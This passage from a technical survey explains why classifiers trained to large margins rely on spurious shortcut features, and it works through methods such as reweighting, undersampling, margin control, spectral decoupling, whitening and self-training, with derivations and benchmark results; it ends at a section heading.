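The total is s² + q(1 − s)², with q = 4k/d + 1/B². It is smallest at s = q/(1 + q), so the shortcut contributes more than the signal whenever q is below 1.

With k = 20, d = 300 and B = 10, q is 0.277 and the best s is 0.22. The shortcut then contributes 0.78 to each majority margin, and the squared length is 0.22, compared with 1 for the signal alone. A new minority example has an average margin of 0.22 − 0.78 = −0.57, and its noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.40. The classifier correctly labels only about 8% of new minority examples, compared with about 99% of new majority examples.

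A larger scale B lets the classifier use the shortcut with a smaller weight. With B = 1 and everything else unchanged, q rises to 1.27 and s to 0.56, so the signal contributes more. Increasing B beyond 10 makes little difference, since nearly all of q then comes from memorising the minority.

The idealised budget is too generous to the shortcut. The noise weights also push the margins of majority examples up or down at random, and the classifier has to keep all of those margins at 1 or more. A standard tool for Gaussian data, the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, accounts for this when n and d are large. If example i needs a noise contribution of at least aᵢ, noise weights of length r can supply all these contributions when

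Σ E[(aᵢ + r·g)₊²] ≤ (d − 2)r²,

where g is a standard normal variable and (·)₊ replaces negative values by zero. For n = 1,000 and k = 20, minimising the total length under this condition gives a signal contribution of 0.46 and a shortcut contribution of 1.07. The shortcut still contributes more than twice as much as the signal. But it stops being the larger of the two at about k = 37, whereas the idealised budget puts that point at k = 74.

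### The theorem and its constants

Theorem 1 of Puli and colleagues makes the argument rigorous. There are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that the max-margin classifier satisfies B·w_sp > w_inv with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) if

- n > N₀,
- the number of minority examples k is at least 1 and below n/10,
- d ≥ C₁·k·log(3n),
- B > C₂·√(d/k).

Whenever B·w_sp > w_inv, the classifier gets at most half of new minority examples right, because their margins are normally distributed around a negative mean.

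The proof compares the shortest separating vector that relies more on the shortcut with the shortest one that relies at least as much on the signal. For the first, it constructs a vector with no signal weight and a squared length of about 4k/d + 1/B², which the condition on B keeps below about 6k/d. Convex duality shows that the second vector's squared length is at least about 6.7k/d. Comparing only with the pure-signal classifier would not be enough, because the second vector may use noise too.

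Since 6 and 6.7 are close, the proof works only if the inner products between noise vectors are tiny, which requires a very large C₁. The proof's definitions give C₂ of about 0.69 and C₁ of about 5.6 million. Any sample size then satisfies the condition on n.

Corollary 1 applies the theorem to models with fewer parameters than training examples, setting d = τn with τ below 1. The max-margin classifier still relies more on the shortcut if k is below both n/10 and τn/(C₁·log(3n)). Earlier work had often blamed such failures on overparameterisation, meaning a model with more capacity than it needs to fit the training data perfectly. The corollary proves that they can occur without it. With the proof's constants, however, the condition allows even one minority example only when n is above 100 million, so the corollary doesn't cover data sets of ordinary size.

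### A run that the max-margin classifier does not explain

Puli and colleagues trained a linear model with d = 300 and B = 10 on 1,000 examples in which the shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time, and tested it on 1,000 in which it agreed 10% of the time. After 50,000 epochs, training accuracy was 100% and training loss was around 10⁻⁹, but test accuracy was below 40%. The model classified about 90% of test examples correctly where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% where it disagreed, although the signal alone would have been enough to classify them all correctly.

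This run meets the theorem's conditions on n and B, since B only needs to exceed 1.2 when k is 100. The number of minority examples, k, has to stay below 100, which is also its expected value, so a random sample meets that condition about half the time. The run falls far short of the condition on d, which would have to be about 4.5 billion with the proof's constants.

Puli and colleagues attribute the failure in this run to the max-margin classifier. A theorem's conditions can be stricter than necessary, so not meeting them would not rule this out, but the calculations above also point against it. With k = 100, q is 1.34 and the best s is 0.57, so even the idealised budget favours the signal. The more accurate calculation gives a signal contribution of about 0.99 and a shortcut contribution of about 0.09, so the max-margin classifier for these data should get nearly every new minority example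 right.

The optimiser is a more likely cause. With ordinary gradient descent, the loss on these data eventually falls roughly like 1/t, where t is the number of steps times the step size. A loss of 10⁻⁹ would require t to be around a billion, far more than 50,000 epochs provide at usual step sizes. Adam reaches that loss much faster, but it favours keeping the largest weight small over keeping the weight vector short. All 298 noise weights can then be as large as the signal weight without raising the largest weight, even though they make the vector 17 times as long.

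In a related experiment with d = 800, Puli and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of Adam with weight decay. Very weak weight decay raised test accuracy to about 50%, but stronger weight decay lowered it below the accuracy reached without any. Their explanation is that when the weight vector has to stay short, the large-scale shortcut lowers the loss more than the signal does.

### When the signal is noisy

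The signal in these data is perfect, so a classifier can use it without memorising any examples. If the signal is noisy, a classifier that relies on it also has to memorise the examples that the signal misclassifies. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) analyses this case. Its signal feature is the label plus noise of variance σ²_core, and its spurious feature is an attribute a, which usually equals the label, plus noise of variance σ²_spu. Each example also has N noise features, scaled so that the squared length of its noise vector is about σ²_noise for any N.

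Memorising one example then adds about 1/σ²_noise to the squared length of the weight vector. If the spurious feature is nearly noise-free, a classifier that uses it only has to memorise the minority group, which adds a total proportional to n_min/σ²_noise. A classifier that uses only the signal has to memorise a fixed fraction of all n examples, which adds a total proportional to n/σ²_noise. When the minority group is small enough, the classifier that uses the spurious feature has the shorter weight vector.

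Their Theorem 1 shows that with enough noise features, the max-margin classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of the examples in its worst group. Without noise features, a classifier trained on reweighted data can keep worst-group error below one quarter under comparable conditions. The theorem requires at least 100 minority examples and 2,000 times as many majority examples, which means at least 200,000. At that size, the variance of the spurious feature must be below 0.004.

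The effect appears in simulations under much milder conditions. Sagawa and colleagues used 3,000 examples with a 90% majority, 100 signal features of variance 100 and 100 spurious features of variance 1. They trained logistic regression on random nonlinear features of these inputs and varied the model's size by changing the number of random features. Worst-group error was lowest, at 28.5%, for a model too small to fit the training data perfectly. It levelled off at around 55% for very large models, although their average error was lower.

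Larger models did worse than small ones on the worst group only when there was a large majority group and the spurious features were less noisy than the signal features. They no longer did worse when the majority and minority groups were the same size, when the spurious features carried no information about the attribute, or when the spurious features were noisier than the signal features.

The same pattern appeared in photographs. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task was to recognise blond hair, which is correlated with gender. Widening a residual network raised its worst-group error from 25.6% to over 60%. In Waterbirds, where the kind of bird is correlated with a land or water background, a model with 90 random features had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while the best model large enough to fit the training data perfectly had 42.4%.

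### Least squares and the price of length

These results depend on training that favors weights with a small norm. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) show in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* how much this matters for linear regression with squared loss. Their inputs consist of d signal features and d spurious features correlated with them, and the label is a linear function of the signal features plus noise. They measure reliance on the spurious features by replacing an input's signal features with those of an independent example and computing the covariance between the model's output and the original label. This covariance is zero for a model that ignores the spurious features.

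Without a penalty, and with enough data for a unique solution, this covariance is zero on average over the label noise. The fitted weights then equal the true weights, which are zero on the spurious features, plus an error caused only by the label noise. The length of the weight vector plays no part because the solution is unique, but on separable classification data it matters even without a penalty.

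Adding a ridge penalty, λ times the squared length of the weights, puts a price on length in regression too. Bombari and Mondelli prove that for large n and d, the covariance is close to

θ*ᵀ Σ (Σ + τI)⁻¹ P Σ θ*,

where θ* holds the true weights, Σ is the covariance matrix of the features and P keeps only the spurious coordinates. The effective penalty τ is the positive solution of 1 − λ/τ = (1/n)·tr((Σ + τI)⁻¹Σ).

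Suppose there is one signal feature and one spurious feature, each with variance 1, and the correlation between them is α. If the true signal weight is 1, the formula becomes α²τ/((1 + τ)² − α²). For α = 0.8, its value is zero at τ = 0, peaks at 0.2 when τ = 0.6, and then falls as a larger penalty shrinks all the weights. At the peak, the signal weight is 0.5 and the spurious weight is 0.25. The penalty favours splitting the weight between the two correlated features because this gives similar predictions with a shorter weight vector.

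They also prove that the penalty with the lowest test loss on data from the training source lies in a range where the covariance is positive and still rising. Tuning the penalty on such data therefore selects a model that relies on the spurious features. For regression on random nonlinear features, they show that overparameterisation acts like an additional ridge penalty, which is a reason to expect larger models to use spurious features even without group reweighting.

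### Reweighting leaves the limit unchanged

A common remedy for group imbalance is to multiply the loss of each minority example by a constant so that both groups count equally. On separable data, this doesn't change the direction to which gradient descent eventually converges. Under the exponential loss, multiplying an example's loss by c gives

c·e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln c)),

which is the same as lowering its margin m by the fixed amount ln c. With 20 minority examples and 980 majority examples, c is 49 and ln c is about 3.9. This is a large change when margins are around 4 and a negligible one when they are around 400. Since all margins grow without limit, reweighted and ordinary training approach the same max-margin classifier. The logistic loss behaves in the same way for large margins.

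Reweighting changes early training. In the data of Puli and colleagues, the first step with balanced groups leaves the shortcut weight at zero because the two groups' gradients for that weight cancel. But high-dimensional noise soon upsets this balance. With k = 20, n = 1,000 and d = 300, each minority example has weight 1/40 in the loss, so a first step of size h raises its margin by h through the signal and by about 300h/40 = 7.5h through its own noise. A majority example gains h from the signal and only about 0.15h from its own noise. With h = 0.2 and the exponential loss, the average margins are then 1.7 for the minority and 0.23 for the majority, which makes the majority's gradient for the shortcut weight about four times as large as the minority's. Upweighting the minority examples thus leads the classifier to memorise them, after which they no longer keep the shortcut weight down.

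If the model is too small to separate the training data, the loss has its minimum at finite weights. Reweighting the examples moves that minimum, so further training does not undo its effect. This is why reweighting worked for Sagawa and colleagues' small models but failed for their large ones.

### Undersampling and other ways to change the limit

Undersampling discards randomly chosen majority examples until the groups are the same size. Unlike reweighting, it removes constraints from the max-margin problem. It also removes most of the hard majority examples that increased the weight norm needed to rely on the signal.

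Sagawa and colleagues found that with undersampling, larger models had lower worst-group and average error. On CelebA, a large network trained on 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network, trained with reweighting on all the data, had errors of 25.6% and 11.3%.

Undersampling leaves a small sample, which is easy to memorise in full. In the example with k = 20 and d = 300, it leaves 40 examples, 20 from each group. The shortcut no longer helps, but memorising all 40 takes a shorter weight vector than using the signal. If the signal contributes s to every margin and noise contributes the remaining 1 − s, the squared length is s² + 40(1 − s)²/300, which is smallest at s = 0.12. Apart from chance imbalances, the resulting classifier gets about 64% of new examples right in each group, compared with 8% on the minority and 99% on the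 majority without undersampling. Puli and colleagues also warn that models overfit more easily after undersampling.

Group labels also make it possible to change the margins the classifier has to reach. Nagarajan and colleagues propose multiplying the minority margins by a small constant c before maximising the smallest margin, which is equivalent to requiring a margin of 1/c from minority examples. In the opening example, where κ = 0.1, the spurious weight is exactly zero at c = 0.1. At c = 0.05 it is −0.91, so the classifier relies on the background in the opposite direction. The constant has to match the skew, so making it as small as possible would be a mistake.

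A loss with a heavier tail makes the effect of reweighting permanent. If the loss falls like 1/m² for large margins, multiplying it by 49 is the same as dividing the margin by 7, which has the same relative effect however long w becomes. Such losses don't lead to the max-margin classifier even without reweighting. Puli and colleagues leave open whether these losses also favour shortcuts, and instead study losses that penalise overly large margins.

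## Equal margins, output penalties and whitening: changing which features training prefers

Max-margin training enforces a minimum margin but no maximum. A classifier that relies on a shortcut tends to give the majority group larger margins than the minority group, as in the cow example, whereas one that uses only an exact signal gives every example the same margin. Training can therefore aim for equal margins without knowing which feature is spurious, and most of the methods in this section do some version of this.

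### When equal margins isolate the signal

Theorem 2 of Puli and colleagues covers the same data as their max-margin result, with a shortcut of scale B, an exact signal and d − 2 noise features. If d is less than the number of examples n, and a weight vector gives every training example the same margin b > 0, then with probability 1 that vector has weight b on the signal and zero on every other feature.

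The proof is short. Let cᵢ be +1 for a majority example and −1 for a minority example, and let δᵢ be the example's noise vector. Equal margins mean that

w_inv + B·w_sp·cᵢ + yᵢ(w_noise·δᵢ) = b for every i.

These are n linear equations in d unknowns. Their coefficient matrix has a column of ones, a column of ±B and d − 2 columns of independent Gaussian numbers. If both groups occur in the data, the first two columns are linearly independent. If n is also at least d, all d columns are almost surely linearly independent, so the equations have at most one solution. The signal-only vector solves them, so it is the only solution.

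The result holds for any scale B, even with a single minority example, but only if d is no larger than n. With more features than examples, many weight vectors give equal margins, and Puli and colleagues note that training then has to select among them. The shortest one can rely mostly on the shortcut. For example, suppose there are k = 20 minority examples, with n = 1,000 and B = 10 as before, but 3,000 noise features. In the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of exactly 1, the signal contributes about 0.05 to each majority margin and the shortcut about 0.90. This classifier misclassifies nearly every new minority example.

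The signal also has to be noise-free. Otherwise, no useful classifier has equal margins, and the closest substitute minimizes the average squared distance of the margins from 1. This is least-squares regression on the labels, which gives weight to any feature that helps predict them. Suppose the signal is the label plus noise of variance 1, and the spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time and has noise of variance 0.01. With plenty of data, the signal then contributes 0.27 to the average majority margin and the spurious feature contributes 0.58, so the average minority margin is −0.31.

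### Losses that penalise large margins

Puli and colleagues turn the idea into training losses, which they call margin control. One of them, the σ-damped loss, replaces the margin m in the logistic loss by a damped version:

log(1 + exp(−m·(1 − σ(m/T)))), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

The temperature T sets the scale. The damped margin rises with m at first, peaks at m ≈ 1.278T and then falls, so the loss is lowest at that margin. (Puli and colleagues give the minimum as 0.278T, which is the damped value at the peak and not the margin itself.)

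By the growth test, majority examples always enlarge the spurious weight under the logistic loss. Under the damped loss, an example's factor aᵢ turns negative once its margin exceeds 1.278T. Both groups then shrink the spurious weight if the majority margins are above that value and the minority margins are below it.

On the linear task where ordinary training stayed below 40% test accuracy, margin control reached 100% within 5,000 epochs. The choice of optimiser probably caused ordinary training to fail, but it matters less with margin control because only one weight vector minimises the loss, so any optimiser that reaches the minimum finds the same solution.

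Puli and colleagues also trained deep networks on CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which toxicity correlates with mentions of demographic groups. They compared margin control with Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast, which both train an ordinary model first and use its errors or predictions to guess the groups. Just Train Twice then gives the guessed minority more weight, and Correct-n-Contrast pulls together the internal representations of examples with the same label. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over two runs. The first number in each cell comes from tuning with group labels on the validation data, and the second from tuning without them.

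| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| σ-damped loss | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| Penalty on squared outputs | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |

The advantage is clearest without group labels, where the two-stage methods sometimes did worse than ordinary training. Margin control also took no longer per epoch than ordinary training, while Correct-n-Contrast took six to nine times as long. But there were only two runs, and the standard deviation for ordinary training on CelebA was 9.4 points. These networks have more parameters than examples, so Theorem 2 does not apply to them.

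Ordinary training can have an effect similar to margin control. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 points depending on the step size and weight decay. The best model came from epoch 13 of a run with large values of both, when the training loss was still about 0.4 in both groups. Puli and colleagues suggest that the large values made training too unstable to increase the margins.

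### Batch normalisation

A change to the model can have the same effect as a change to the loss. Batch normalisation subtracts a quantity's average over a batch of examples and divides the result by the quantity's standard deviation. Cao, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Batch Normalization in Linear Models*, applied it to the output of a linear classifier, using the whole training set as the batch, and multiplied the result by a trainable scale. They proved that, with small initial weights and a small step size, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to a classifier with equal margins on all training examples if such a classifier exists.

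The margins become equal quickly. Cao and colleagues show that the average squared difference between the normalised margins of two training examples falls at least as fast as exp(−c·log² t) for some c > 0. If c were 1, this bound would be about 6×10⁻¹⁰ at t = 100, while the rate for ordinary training, 1/log t, would still be 0.22. On the four-point data, the difference between margins comes entirely from the background, so the spurious share vanishes at a similar rate.

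However, the constant c is proportional to λ_min/λ_max^(3/2), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest variances of the inputs along any direction. With p = 0.9, raising the background's scale from 1 to 10 makes this factor about 230 times smaller, so the guarantee is weakest when the shortcut has a large scale.

The result also implicitly requires both classes to have the same number of examples. Equal margins are otherwise impossible, because subtracting the average output makes the outputs sum to zero over the training set. The theorem covers normalisation of the classifier's final output. The residual networks that rely on backgrounds in Waterbirds already use batch normalisation, but on their hidden features.

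### Gradient starvation

Equal margins also matter for a feature that training has barely begun to use. Once one feature gives an example a large margin, the example's factor aᵢ is small, so the example contributes little to the weights of its other features. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

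They consider a class in which every example contains feature 1 and only a fraction λ also contains feature 2. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so both are perfect evidence. Suppose training stops when the network assigns every example of the class a probability of at least 1 − δ. For a small network with suitable initial weights, the probability it assigns to an input with feature 2 alone is then at most

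1/(1 + e^(−λ·log((1 − δ)/δ))).

For λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, the bound is 72%. Rarity alone accounts for it. If every example kept the same factor throughout training, feature 2 would get a tenth of the updates that feature 1 gets, and the probability would equal the bound. Starvation lowers the probability further. In a linear classifier trained on the exponential loss, the two weights satisfy w₁ = w₂ + 9(e^(w₂) − 1). When w₁ reaches 9.21, which gives the same confidence, w₂ is 0.67 instead of 0.92, and the probability is 66%.

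The same effect occurs in the four-point data, which have no rare feature. As the background weight rises to its plateau, the bracket in the equation for w_inv falls from 1 to 2√(p(1 − p)). This reduces the gradient on the signal weight by 40% for p = 0.9 and by 80% for p = 0.99.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested the idea on photographs of cats and dogs. They brightened all the dogs and darkened all the cats, then trained a standard deep network. It classified every modified test image correctly but only 43.2% of the unmodified ones, which is worse than guessing.

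They also analysed the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), whose factor stays at 1 until the margin reaches 1 and then drops to zero. Because the gradient doesn't fade as the margin nears the target, training finishes much sooner. On the four-point data with p = 0.9 and B = 1, the majority margin reaches 1 at t = 0.56 and the minority margin at t = 5, when the weights are exactly (1, 0). But the hinge loss doesn't penalise margins above 1, so on other data training can stop at a solution with unequal margins that still uses the shortcut.

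### Spectral decoupling

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) defines the effect in general terms and proposes a remedy. For a linear model, it decomposes the matrix whose rows are the vectors yᵢxᵢ into orthogonal directions, each with a strength. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if strengthening feature 1 lowers the trained model's response to feature 2. Theorem 2 proves that this happens under the logistic loss with weight decay when two features have different strengths and occur partly in the same examples. The theorem covers neural networks only when they are wide enough to behave like linear functions of their parameters.

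The remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay by a penalty on the squared output. In terms of the margin, the loss per example is

log(1 + e^(−m)) + (λ/2)·m².

Its minimum lies where 1/(1 + e^m) = λm. This equation doesn't involve other examples or feature strengths, so if the model can set each margin freely, every example ends up with the same margin.

On the four-point data with p = 0.9 and B = 1, an output penalty of λ = 0.02 gives a target margin of 2.82. The ratio w_sp/w_inv falls to 0.1 near t = 76 and to 0.01 near t = 215, while ordinary training reaches 0.1 only near t = 100,000. The output penalty eventually removes all of the spurious weight, whereas weight decay on the same data leaves some permanently. The time needed grows like 1/(1 − p), so with p = 0.99 the ratio reaches 0.1 near t = 760.

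Pezeshki and colleagues derive starvation by assuming that different training examples are nearly orthogonal. Puli and colleagues point out that their own data badly violate this assumption, since two majority examples with the same label have an inner product of B² + 1 = 101 before noise. Spectral decoupling still reached 100% test accuracy on these data. Equal margins explain this success without requiring orthogonal examples.

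On CelebA, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. This version of the method used a separate penalty and target output for each class, so it had four settings to tune. Part of the gain is due to the low baseline, since Puli and colleagues reached 72.8% with ordinary training after tuning the step size and weight decay.

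Pezeshki and colleagues also tested their penalty on Colored MNIST, a digit task in which 25% of the labels are wrong and colour agrees with the label for 85% of the training examples but only 10% of the test examples. The penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images. Theory does not predict this gain, because colour matches the training labels more often than the digit does (85% against 75%), so the best classifier for the training data follows the colour whenever the two disagree. Pezeshki and colleagues chose the settings on the test environment, and they present the result only as evidence that the penalty can control which features a network uses. On images that showed only colour, their network and the ordinary one were both 9.4% accurate, but theirs was less confident.

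### Two features that never disagree

A loss that depends only on margins can't separate a shortcut from the signal if the two agree on every training example. Suppose every input is x = y(B, 1), where the first coordinate is the shortcut and the second is the signal. Then yx = (B, 1) for every example, so every gradient update is a multiple of (B, 1). Weights that start at zero therefore remain a multiple of (B, 1), and the loss or penalty determines only which multiple. The shortcut contributes B² times as much to the margin as the signal does, so when B = 10 it accounts for 99% of the margin.

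Spectral decoupling cannot help here, because the decomposition of Pezeshki and colleagues yields only one feature in these data. Scaling each coordinate to variance 1 does change the ratio, since both features then equal y and receive the same weight. Sign descent also gives them equal weights. But half the margin still comes from the shortcut, and we can't use the labels to identify which half to remove.

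### Whitening

A shortcut with a large scale has an advantage because of how the max-margin classifier measures length, and changing the inputs can remove that advantage. Whitening subtracts the mean, rotates the inputs so that their coordinates are uncorrelated, and divides each new coordinate by its standard deviation. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) analyse how whitening affects linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the internal features of an existing neural network.

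Suppose the inputs have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ = UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are orthogonal directions and Λ holds the variances λ_k along them. Define the whitened input z = Λ^(−1/2)Uᵀx and the matching weights v = Λ^(1/2)Uᵀw. The output is unchanged, since v·z = w·x, but the squared length becomes

‖w‖² = Σ v_k²/λ_k.

Each z_k has variance 1, so v_k is the typical size of direction k's contribution to the output. For the same contribution, a direction with variance 25 adds only 1/25 as much to the squared length as a direction with variance 1. The max-margin classifier minimises this length, so it favours high-variance directions. After whitening, it minimises Σ v_k² instead, so equal contributions add the same amount in every direction. Weight decay also favours high-variance directions, and whitening removes this bias too.

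Standardisation, which scales each feature to variance 1, does only part of this because it does not remove correlations between features. In the earlier case with 20 minority examples and 300 features, it amounts to changing B from 10 to 1, which raises the signal's contribution but does not remove the shortcut's.

Whitening also favors equal margins. On whitened data, Σ v_k² equals the sum of the squared training margins divided by n − 1, so the max-margin classifier minimizes the sum of squared margins while keeping every margin at least 1. If a classifier with every margin equal to 1 exists, it is the solution. When d is below n, Theorem 2 of Puli and colleagues then implies that this classifier uses only the signal. Holstege and colleagues also show that spectral decoupling in a linear model is the same as logistic regression on whitened data with ordinary weight decay.

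### The whitening theorem and its limits

For more noise features than examples, Holstege and colleagues prove a separate result. In their data the signal is y plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The spurious feature is γ times the sum of an attribute a and noise of the same variance, and the correlation between a and y is ρ. There are q noise features with total variance σ_ε², and the two classes are the same size. If n and q grow so that q/n approaches a constant ψ > 1, Theorem 1 gives the limits of the max-margin weights after whitening, expressed in the original coordinates. With ζ = 1 + σ²,

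w_inv → (ζ − ρ²)/(ζ² − ρ²) and w_sp → ρσ²/(γ(ζ² − ρ²)).

Suppose σ = 0.1, γ = 5 and the correlation ρ is 0.8, so the attribute agrees with the label for 90% of the examples. The signal weight is 0.37/0.3801, or about 0.973, and the spurious weight is 0.008/1.9005, or about 0.004. The spurious feature has a scale of 5, so it contributes 5 × 0.004, or about 0.02, to a typical majority margin. This contribution doesn't depend on γ, so enlarging the spurious feature no longer increases its influence.

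These limits are the least-squares weights, so they depend on the signal having little noise. If the signal's noise variance rises to 1 and nothing else changes, the same calculation gives the earlier contributions of 0.27 and 0.58, and the classifier follows the spurious feature.

The limits also hide some remaining preference for large-scale features. The proof shows that for q > n, whitening with the covariance of the training sample produces the shortest weight vector, in the original coordinates, that gives every example a margin of exactly 1. Its weights on the two features are approximately

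(I/n + αS)⁻¹ αb, with α = ψ/(σ_ε²(ψ − 1)),

where S holds the average products of the two features with each other and b their average products with the label. The term I/n carries the preference for large scales, and it disappears only as n grows. In their simulations Holstege and colleagues use n = 1,000 and σ_ε = 20. With 2,000 noise features, the formula gives a signal contribution of 0.64 and a spurious contribution of 0.28, and the classifier gets about 93% of new minority examples right. If each noise feature keeps variance 1, as in the data of Puli and colleagues, σ_ε² grows with n and the term never disappears. The example with 3,000 noise features and a shortcut contribution of 0.90 is such a case, so whitening with the sample covariance would not help there.

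Whitening has a different problem when q is close to n. The sample then has almost no variance along some noise directions, and whitening greatly enlarges them. In the limit of Theorem 1, the noise weights add a random amount to the output on a new example, with variance τ²/(ψ − 1), where τ² is about 0.0097 in the worked case. For ψ = 2, the standard deviation of this amount is about 0.1, which is too small to matter. For ψ = 1.01, it is about 1, as large as the signal's contribution, and only about 83% of new minority examples are classified correctly. Holstege and colleagues avoid this problem with a shrinkage estimator, which corrects the estimated variances before whitening. With this correction, accuracy in their simulations was nearly perfect for q below n and well above that of ordinary training for larger q.

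### Whitening on benchmarks, and when it hurts

On Waterbirds, whitening the features of a residual network raised a linear probe's worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points, while standardising them lowered it by about 10. Whitening also helped significantly on CelebA. These probes use 2,048 features, fewer than the 4,795 training examples in Waterbirds, so the benchmarks are in the easier case for whitening. Holstege and colleagues chose the weight decay strength without group labels.

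On MultiNLI, whitening also moved the probe to lower-variance directions but did not significantly change its worst-group accuracy. The task there is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and negation words correlate with contradiction. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature and may be needed for the task. Adding whitening to existing methods that refit the last layer helped mainly on Waterbirds.

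Whitening is meant for cases where the spurious feature has higher variance than the signal. If the signal has the higher variance, whitening removes a useful preference for it. Holstege and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wadia and others, who found that whitening can hurt generalisation because it removes information about the data's variances.

Whitening can greatly reduce accuracy even when the data contain no shortcut. Suppose 100 examples have a signal of scale 10 that always predicts the label, and 1,000 noise features of variance 1. The max-margin classifier gets about 90% of each margin from the signal and classifies nearly every new example correctly. Whitening with the true covariance matrix divides the signal by 10, so memorising the training examples with noise requires a much smaller weight norm than using the signal. The signal's share of each margin drops to about 10%, and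 accuracy on new examples falls to a little over 60%.

### Shifting outputs with held-out predictions

The methods so far treat all examples alike. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) introduced memorisation-aware training, which adjusts the loss for each example according to how well a model predicts it without having trained on it. A model that has memorised a minority example gets it right, but a model that relies on the shortcut and hasn't trained on the example gets it wrong.

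The motivation is a theorem similar to the max-margin result of Puli and colleagues. It states that ordinary training learns the signal when there are no noise features and follows the spurious attribute when there are. For the second part, Bayat and colleagues require only that the number of noise features be much larger than log n. This condition looks too weak because it allows far fewer noise features than minority examples, and memorising the minority then requires a larger weight norm than using the signal. The claim is plausible when there are enough noise features to fit the minority group.

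The method works in three steps:

1. Train two auxiliary networks on random halves of the data, in a way that encourages each to rely on the shortcut, and record each network's predictions on the half it did not see.
2. Calibrate these predictions by checking how often each predicted class matches the true label. This gives a probability P(y | x) for each label.
3. Train the final model with the logarithms of these probabilities added to its outputs, and leave them out when the model is used.

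With two classes, the third step replaces each margin m in the loss with m + s, where s is the log of the ratio of the true label's probability to the other label's. On the four-point data with p = 0.9, auxiliary models that predict from the background give s = ln 9 ≈ 2.2 for majority examples and −2.2 for minority examples. At w = 0, the logistic factor is therefore 0.1 for majority examples and 0.9 for minority examples, instead of 0.5 for both. The two groups' total pulls on the background weight, 0.9 × 0.1 from the majority and 0.1 × 0.9 from the minority, are equal and opposite, so the weight doesn't start to grow.

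The cancellation is temporary because, at large margins, a fixed shift in an example's margin is equivalent to a fixed weight on its loss. Memorisation-aware training therefore becomes a form of reweighting late in training. On the four-point data, it then gives the minority nine times the weight of the majority, and the background weight levels off at −1.10, as far from zero as in ordinary training but with the opposite sign. On separable data, it also approaches the same max-margin classifier as ordinary training. Early stopping is therefore important to the method, and Bayat and colleagues stop when worst-group accuracy on validation data no longer improves.

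A noisy signal causes less trouble here than it does for equal margins. When the signal is noisy, the loss has its minimum at finite weights. If the signal and the background are also independent given the label, the shift already accounts for all the information the background gives about the label, so the final model needs no weight on the background.

With group labels on the validation data, the method had higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary training: 88.1% versus 72.6% on Waterbirds, 90.5% versus 47.2% on CelebA, 74.6% versus 67.9% on MultiNLI, and 74.0% versus 69.5% on CivilComments. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 97.3% to 90.4%. Without any group labels, the method's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 68.1%, barely above the 67.2% of ordinary training.

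The method works only if the auxiliary models rely on the spurious feature. If they predict from a noisy signal instead, the shift already contains the signal's information, and the final model learns the spurious feature. If they predict perfectly from an exact signal, the shift grows without limit, the loss is close to zero from the start, and the final model learns almost nothing.

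## Self-training on unlabelled data in which the spurious correlation is absent

If the shortcut and the signal agree on every labelled example, a classifier can't use the labels to distinguish them. Unlabelled data can help if the two features don't always agree there. For example, a large collection of animal photographs from many countries will include cows on sand, even if nobody has labelled them. Self-training continues training the classifier on such data, using its own predictions as labels.

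Chen and colleagues show that self-training can either remove a spurious feature or reinforce it, and they prove conditions under which the spurious weight goes to zero. A classifier that relies on the background, for example, makes mistakes because of it, and training on those mistakes could reinforce them.

### The objective and pseudo-labels

Training starts from a classifier fitted to labelled source data, in which the spurious features correlate with the label. In the unlabelled target data, y is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the signal features x₁ depend on y. The spurious features x₂ are Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance Σ₂, and they are independent of both x₁ and y. Training on the target data lowers

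L(w) = E exp(−|w·x|)

by gradient descent with renormalisation:

w ← (w − η∇L(w)) / ‖w − η∇L(w)‖.

The loss is a stand-in for predictive entropy. Both fall as the output moves away from zero in either direction, so lowering either makes the classifier more confident in its existing predictions. They differ somewhat for confident predictions, where entropy falls like (1 + |w·x|)·e^(−|w·x|), but Chen and colleagues found that they had the same effect in a test on coloured digits.

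Pseudo-labelling gives each unlabelled example the label ŷ = sign(w·x) and trains on ŷ as if it were the true label. With the exponential loss, the gradient for one example is −ŷx·exp(−ŷ(w·x)). At the weights that produced the pseudo-label, ŷ(w·x) equals |w·x|, so this is the gradient of exp(−|w·x|). If the classifier relabels the data after every step, pseudo-labelling and entropy minimisation therefore produce the same weights throughout. If it keeps the labels for many steps, the two can diverge, because an example whose output changes sign keeps its old label.

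### Why the spurious weight can shrink

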